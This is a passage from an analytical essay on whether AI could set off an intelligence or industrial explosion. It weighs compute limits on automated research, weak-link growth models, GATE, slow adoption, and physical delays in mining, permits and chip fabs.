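The same calculation with fixed experimental compute, an elasticity of 1 and a two-thirds weight on compute gives the opposite result, with each doubling taking 46% longer than the one before. Software would take about 55 months to become 32 times as efficient, compared with 14 months if compute imposed no limit. Both figures leave out the initial jump from adding millions of AI researchers, which could make the early doublings much faster.

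The estimates of r could be too high or too low. Researchers measured r while compute was growing quickly, so they may have attributed to software some gains that came from more chips. The estimates also mostly exclude improvements made after pretraining, and including those would raise them. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on a compute bottleneck mixed. They think the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

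### Evidence from 2026

The newest simulation study, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), found a software-only explosion in 49% of 200,000 simulations, but it leaves out the compute for experiments. It models progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and in efficiency, which is how much research a unit of compute yields on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

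Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. In the baseline case, doubling the cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep progress from slowing. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as a probability. Accounting for a shortage of chips for experiments would presumably lower the figure.

Tadepalli also uses an elasticity of 0.61, but it measures how easily one research task, such as writing code, can replace another, such as designing an experiment. It doesn't directly measure whether thinking can replace experiments, so it shouldn't be used as a new estimate for Whitfill and Wu's model.

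Another approach, which doesn't need the elasticity, is to estimate how much research effort each improvement in AI adds. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive while the company's models gained about 16 points, a compound increase of about 9% per point.

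The true figure for that period was probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because coding and other labour are only part of research. But the gain per point has been rising, and the calculation averages over more than a year. The result suggests that progress wasn't yet self-sustaining, but doesn't show whether it soon will be.

#### How AI companies divide their chips

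Running AI researchers uses chips that a company could have used for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have been at most 1% at the start. The median researcher's use of agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August, according to an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026).

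Companies are putting more compute into labour as AI makes it cheaper, but this doesn't show that the elasticity is high, because coding agents mostly replace human work, which is also labour. The agents' share of the budget could grow from almost nothing to a large part even if thinking and experiments couldn't replace each other at all. Estimating the elasticity requires data on how spending on people and agents together has changed relative to spending on experiments, which OpenAI hasn't published.

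A chip shortage would probably slow automated research more than human research, because it would limit the number of automated researchers as well as the number of experiments. One commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* guesses that a fivefold cut in compute would slow algorithmic progress about twofold with human researchers and about 3.5-fold with fully automated research.

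More agents also don't always produce proportionally more research. Cunningham and colleagues report that in July METR tested how well agents could speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human researchers kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

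The agents seem to have run out of good ideas. A shortage of compute probably didn't stop them, because their budget included chips for experiments. With agents like these, 100 times as many would provide much less than 100 times the research labour, so progress on a fixed stock of chips would be slower than in the worked example. Better models could change this quickly.

Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR list several possible limits in *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), including experiments, training compute and data. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

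#### Tests that could settle the elasticity

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, in which companies ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

A survey asking managers about the effect of doubling their researchers would probably reveal little about the elasticity. With equal weights, doubling researchers would raise research effort by 38% at an elasticity of 0.7 and by 47% at 2.58, and few managers could estimate their team's output precisely enough to tell the two apart. A tenfold increase in labour would be much more informative, because it would multiply research effort by 2.4 at 0.7 and by 4.6 at 2.58. Hiring ten times as many people for a test is impractical, but a company could give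 some teams ten times as many agents and hold their compute for experiments fixed.

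## Following AI gains into factories, mines and economic growth

AI research produces findings and software, and turning them into chips, metals or electricity takes many more steps. Suppose AI found a coating that protected etching machines as well as yttrium oxide does. A supplier would have to make samples, and toolmakers and chipmakers would have to test them. The supplier would also need a production line, with enough power and raw materials to run it. AI might cut the search for the coating from years to days, but chipmakers would gain nothing until the first approved parts arrived.

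Cars needed better roads, tyres, brakes and fuel networks before they could reshape the economy. The technology publisher O'Reilly compares this with today's shortages of chips, data centres and power. Economists disagree about how much such delays will hold back growth from AI.

### How the slowest tasks limit growth

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and nothing can speed up 20 of them. If AI does the other 80 hours of work instantly, the job takes 20 hours and is five times as fast. The general formula is:

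speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/v)

Here f is the share of the time that stays fixed and v is how many times faster the rest becomes. If AI does the other 80 hours of work ten times as fast, the whole job is 3.6 times as fast. Even infinite speed on those hours would raise that only to five, and going beyond five requires shortening the fixed part.

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply a similar idea to the whole economy. Every task in their model is essential, and the tasks that improve least are "weak links" that limit total output. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3, so that more of one task is a poor replacement for another. If AI became infinitely productive at work that makes up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, GDP would grow by a factor of:

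gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table applies this formula to several shares. The last column uses roughly the elasticity in GATE, an Epoch AI model that predicts much faster growth.

| Work that AI does with infinite productivity | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.9% | +2% | +3% |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | +19% | +50% | +87% |
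| 95% of all work | 3.6 times | 20 times | 100 times |
| 99% of all work | 7.2 times | 100 times | About 1,200 times |

The 19% for cognitive work (18% in Jones and Tonetti's draft) is probably too low even if their elasticity is right. The formula holds the rest of the economy fixed, so the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces do no other work. If they all moved to physical work and did it as well as the people already there, GDP would rise by about 48%. Retraining takes time and many people wouldn't want to move, so the gain would probably be between 19% and 48%.

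Computers are the best historical evidence for weak links. A desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) shows that information technology's share of the US economy has also stayed below about 4.5% since 1985.

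Computers improved enormously without speeding up economic growth, so a huge improvement in one input doesn't necessarily make growth faster. The comparison is weaker for AI that can do almost any task, because people still had to decide what faster computers should calculate.

#### When machines take over the weak links

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation keeps spreading and helps produce new ideas. If automation continues as in the past, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

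Growth is much faster if machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. It passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a newer version, which Jones presented in May, growth reaches 13% by 2040. He concludes that growth could explode, but slowly, and cites self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years since a well-known US government contest in 2005.

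Infinite income is impossible. The model's production function has only capital and labour as inputs, so the simulated economy never runs short of ore, land or electricity. It also has none of the construction delays of a real chip factory. These omissions make the fast scenario too optimistic about physical output.

The dates also depend on very uncertain data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over in different years, a measurement they call "heroic". They used these estimates to calculate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people in the private business sector. If automation had spread at half the estimated rate, that minimum would fall to 0.1 percentage points. The growth forecasts depend on these estimates, though the argument about weak links does not.

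#### Human checks and general-purpose robots

People could remain a weak link because someone has to check AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the essential 1% of human oversight will hold back growth. By the formula above, output could still grow sevenfold at an elasticity of 0.3, so the economy can become much richer even with a permanent human bottleneck.

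Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that human labour will stop being the weak link much sooner than Jones expects. It forecasts robots that match a typical person at general work around the end of this decade, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. After that, limits such as energy would matter more than the supply of workers.

Bayesian Investor bases this forecast partly on METR's time horizons, which mainly measure work on a computer. Robots that can rewire a house would be a big step beyond that. Bayesian Investor cites progress in robot dexterity and considers the remaining problems mostly ordinary hardware engineering. Even if that is right, companies would still have to make the motors, batteries and magnets for many millions of robots, so the growth forecast also depends on how fast they can build factories.

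### The case for an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought expect robots and factories to speed up their own production. *The industrial explosion* describes three stages:

1. AI directs human workers and makes them more productive. Physical output grows tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. With current physical technology, the whole system could copy itself about once a year.
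3. Very small machines build structures with atomic precision, and production doubles even faster.

Output that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for output doubling every week. They think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason to agree is that a second identical factory can produce as much as the first, whereas new ideas get harder to find.

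#### The tenfold gain from AI-directed workers

The weak-link formula casts doubt on the first stage. At an elasticity of 0.3, automating all cognitive work raises GDP by 19%, or by 48% if the displaced workers move to physical jobs. A tenfold increase would require AI to make physical work far more productive.

AI could do this by giving every worker expert instructions and planning the work better. Fab construction gives some idea of how much expertise can help. Taiwanese crews build about 1.8 times as fast as US crews, partly because they work around the clock. AI might improve on the best crews, but 1.8 times is far short of ten times.

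#### Construction delays and doubling times

The yearly doubling in the second stage depends on whether that year includes the time to build and start up a new factory. Suppose existing factories could make enough equipment to double production in a year, but the equipment took a further D years to install and bring into use. The growth rate r would then solve:

r = g × e^(−r × D)

Here g is the growth rate without the delay. In the equation, equipment entering service today comes from the smaller number of factories that existed D years ago.

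| Delay before new equipment is in use | Doubling time if it would otherwise be one year | Doubling time if it would otherwise be one week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 1 week |
| 1 year | 19 months | 3.2 months |
| 2 years | 24 months | 5.3 months |

A two-year delay would halve the growth rate in the slower case. In the faster case, doublings would take more than 20 times as long, but production would still double more than twice a year. Lead times can therefore greatly slow an industrial explosion without stopping it. Robots might also shorten the delay as they took over construction.

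#### Materials for the new factories

Every part of the supply chain would have to keep up with the doublings. If robots and their factories used 1% of the world's 2025 copper mine output in the first year and doubled their use every year, they would need more than all of it by the eighth year. Halving the copper in each robot would delay this by only one year.

A new mine takes an average of 16 years to go from discovery to production, and AI and robots could shorten some of that time. But for annual doublings to continue, mining would have to expand at a similar rate or manufacturers would have to keep finding substitutes.

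Davidson and MacAskill also discuss natural resource limits and why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in an industrial explosion. Such governments could, for example, approve mines, power lines and factory sites more quickly.

The direction of the argument is convincing if robots can do nearly all physical work, because workforce growth would then depend on factories instead of births. The yearly doubling time is much less certain, and the slowest essential material or factory could lengthen it.

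### What GATE adds to the growth forecasts

In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), AI investment pays for chips and better algorithms, which let AI automate more tasks. The resulting growth across the economy pays for more investment.

In the default setting of the model in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks. For growth to exceed 30%, AI must be able to do about 50–70% of tasks.

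Potlogea and Ho also ran a more cautious version in which investors are uncertain how far automation can go, AI companies capture only part of the benefits of their research, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. The world economy still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asia's fastest-growing economies in the 20th century.

GATE's results differ from Jones and Tonetti's partly because of the elasticity, which by default is equivalent to about 0.61 in GATE. In the earlier table, automating all cognitive work adds 87% to GDP at 0.61 but only 19% at 0.3. This comparison is rough because GATE applies its elasticity only to tasks that people do.

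#### The missing robots

GATE's biggest problem for judging physical bottlenecks is its assumption that AI without a body can perfectly replace human labour in every task. In the model, a data centre could replace plumbers and miners without robots. Epoch AI acknowledges this and says real AI would probably need additional equipment.

The model described in the technical paper *GATE* (2025) includes some physical limits. It makes it more expensive to expand the stock of chips and other capital quickly, and users can include a fixed supply of land or natural resources. Higher costs only partly capture lead times, because paying more doesn't shorten every wait.

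The default results are also hard to believe as forecasts. GATE calculates that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 50 times the $500 billion commitment for OpenAI's Stargate project. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider GATE's default projection of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

They reply that critics fault the model for opposite reasons. It omits robots and the slow spread of new technology, but it also omits technological progress outside AI, which would make growth faster. They conclude that no one can justifiably be confident about whether explosive growth will happen. That seems reasonable, although the missing robots matter more for a forecast of factories and mines than for one of software or office work.

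Some economists expect far less than GATE predicts. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Jones and Tonetti cite a reply by Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. Both estimates date from 2024, before AI agents could complete long tasks, so they may be too low for the next decade.

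### Why adoption may be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argue that AI changes the economy only when people put it to use. Developers must turn a new method into a reliable product, users must learn to work with it, and organisations and laws must then adapt. In their view, an AI that improves its own design can't remove these limits because they lie outside the AI. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

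Narayanan estimates in *AI as Normal Technology* that 40% of US adults use generative AI, but that it accounts for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. He calculates a gain in labour productivity of 0.125–0.875%, which implies that people are about 25% more productive while using AI. At that rate, people would have to use AI for many more of their work hours before it had a large effect. He expects this to take decades, as it did when factories had to reorganise their work to use electricity.

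National statistics offer some evidence that adoption is slow. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, find a pattern consistent with weak links and with companies investing too little in reorganising their work. But they see the rapid fall in the price of AI services as a sign of much wider use in the coming years.

Bontadini and colleagues also report from related work that software-producing industries make up about 6% of the US nonfarm economy but contributed more than 40% of its recent acceleration in productivity. A sector's share of GDP can therefore greatly understate its contribution to growth. The results are preliminary, and official statistics still do not reliably separate AI from other software and cloud services.

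*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the main reply to the case for slow adoption, which is that more advanced AI might learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve its own deployment problems. Electricity took decades to raise productivity, so small gains from AI today don't show that its eventual effect will be small. But the paper also notes that robots, factories and infrastructure take time to build.

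Narayanan's figures are a poor guide to future AI agents, because they count the hours in which people use AI. An agent that works on its own all night adds nothing to those hours. Slow adoption seems more likely in hospitals and government than in chipmaking. TSMC can sell every extra chip it makes, so it has a strong reason to adopt anything that helps it make more. Equipment and construction are likely to be bigger obstacles for such a company than reluctance to use AI.

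### Whether AI shortens the physical steps

When a company announces that AI will speed up a project, the important figure is how many months sooner the project will start producing. Even if AI makes one step much faster, production won't start sooner if the next step has to wait for something else.

#### Finding and drilling ore

KoBold Metals, a US company that explores in Zambia and the DRC, uses AI to choose where to drill. In the DRC it has mainly sought lithium, which would do little to ease a shortage of copper, cobalt or tantalum. An exploration agreement or a promising drill result is also only an early step towards a working mine.

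The 16 years start at discovery, so finding a deposit sooner doesn't shorten them. AI can save time after discovery if it helps geologists map the ore with fewer drill holes. If drilling and engineering studies took four of the 16 years and AI halved that time, the mine would still take 14 years, and a deposit discovered today would start producing in 2040.

Crews still have to drill the remaining holes, take the rock to a laboratory and dig the mine. At Resolution Copper in Arizona, Rio Tinto needed a land swap before it could test parts of the ore, and better software couldn't have replaced that swap.

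#### Drafting permits

AI could probably help more with environmental reviews. Agencies spent 18 months on the draft statement for Micron's New York factory. If AI had halved that time, and every later step had followed nine months sooner, the federal decision would have come in March 2025 instead of December.

Micron would then have had only a few weeks to clear the trees before the bats returned in April. If it hadn't finished in time, it might have lost much of the nine months. AI also can't shorten a public comment period unless the government changes the rules. Faster drafting could lengthen the whole process if the draft had serious errors and a court sent it back.

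#### Designing and building a fab

Exyte uses virtual commissioning, which means testing a digital model of a fab before construction. Its *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* reports that the method will save a large German fab millions of dollars a year in operating costs and tens of thousands of tonnes of carbon emissions. The company says the method usually pays for itself in less than six months. Exyte also simulates different construction schedules, but it doesn't say how much sooner any fab opened.

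The schedules for US fabs show how much time AI could save. If AI halved the 14 months of design and permits before construction, the wait would fall from 44 months to 37. If robots and better planning also let US builders work as fast as Taiwanese ones, the wait would fall by another 11 months. With both changes, a fab approved today would start production in February 2029 instead of August 2030.

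These assumptions are optimistic, and most of the saving would come from the construction site. Exyte expects robots to ease the shortage of workers, but the robots would have to be able to do the job, and concrete would still need time to cure.

#### Raising production and yield

Cabili reports that TSMC already uses Nvidia's AI tools in its fabs to raise yield, reduce defects and speed up production, but gives no figures for the time saved. The most useful result would be a shorter ramp-up to full production.

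Suppose engineers need six rounds of changes to bring a fab to full output, and each round takes three months because they have to wait for new wafers. The ramp takes 18 months. If AI helps them find the right settings in four rounds, the ramp takes 12 months. If output rises steadily during the ramp, the fab makes a third more working chips in its first 18 months than it would have without AI.

In this example, AI reduces the number of rounds but not the time each one takes. Engineers could run some tests on a computer, but they still need real wafers to confirm that the process works. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, allows one to two years to ramp up production. He may be underestimating future AI, but his company already uses current AI tools.

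#### Designing chips and replacing scarce materials

AI may help soonest with chip design, because existing fabs can make better chips. The average Nvidia chip became roughly twice as powerful between 2025 and 2026. If that pace continued and AI brought each generation forward by six months, the chips on sale at any time would be about 41% more powerful than they would otherwise be. The gain would be smaller if the new chips needed more memory or packaging than suppliers could provide.

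Designing chips faster wouldn't shorten the roughly seven months between the fab and a running data centre. If engineers found a serious fault in the first wafers of a new chip, they would also have to correct the design and wait for another batch.

AI can also search for materials that use less of a scarce metal, such as a coating without yttrium. Customers would still have to approve the new material, and approving even a new source of a familiar laser gas takes 3 to 18 months. A new coating has to survive long exposure to plasma without shedding particles. To confirm that it lasts a year, engineers have to run it for a year, unless a shorter, harsher test reliably predicts the wear.
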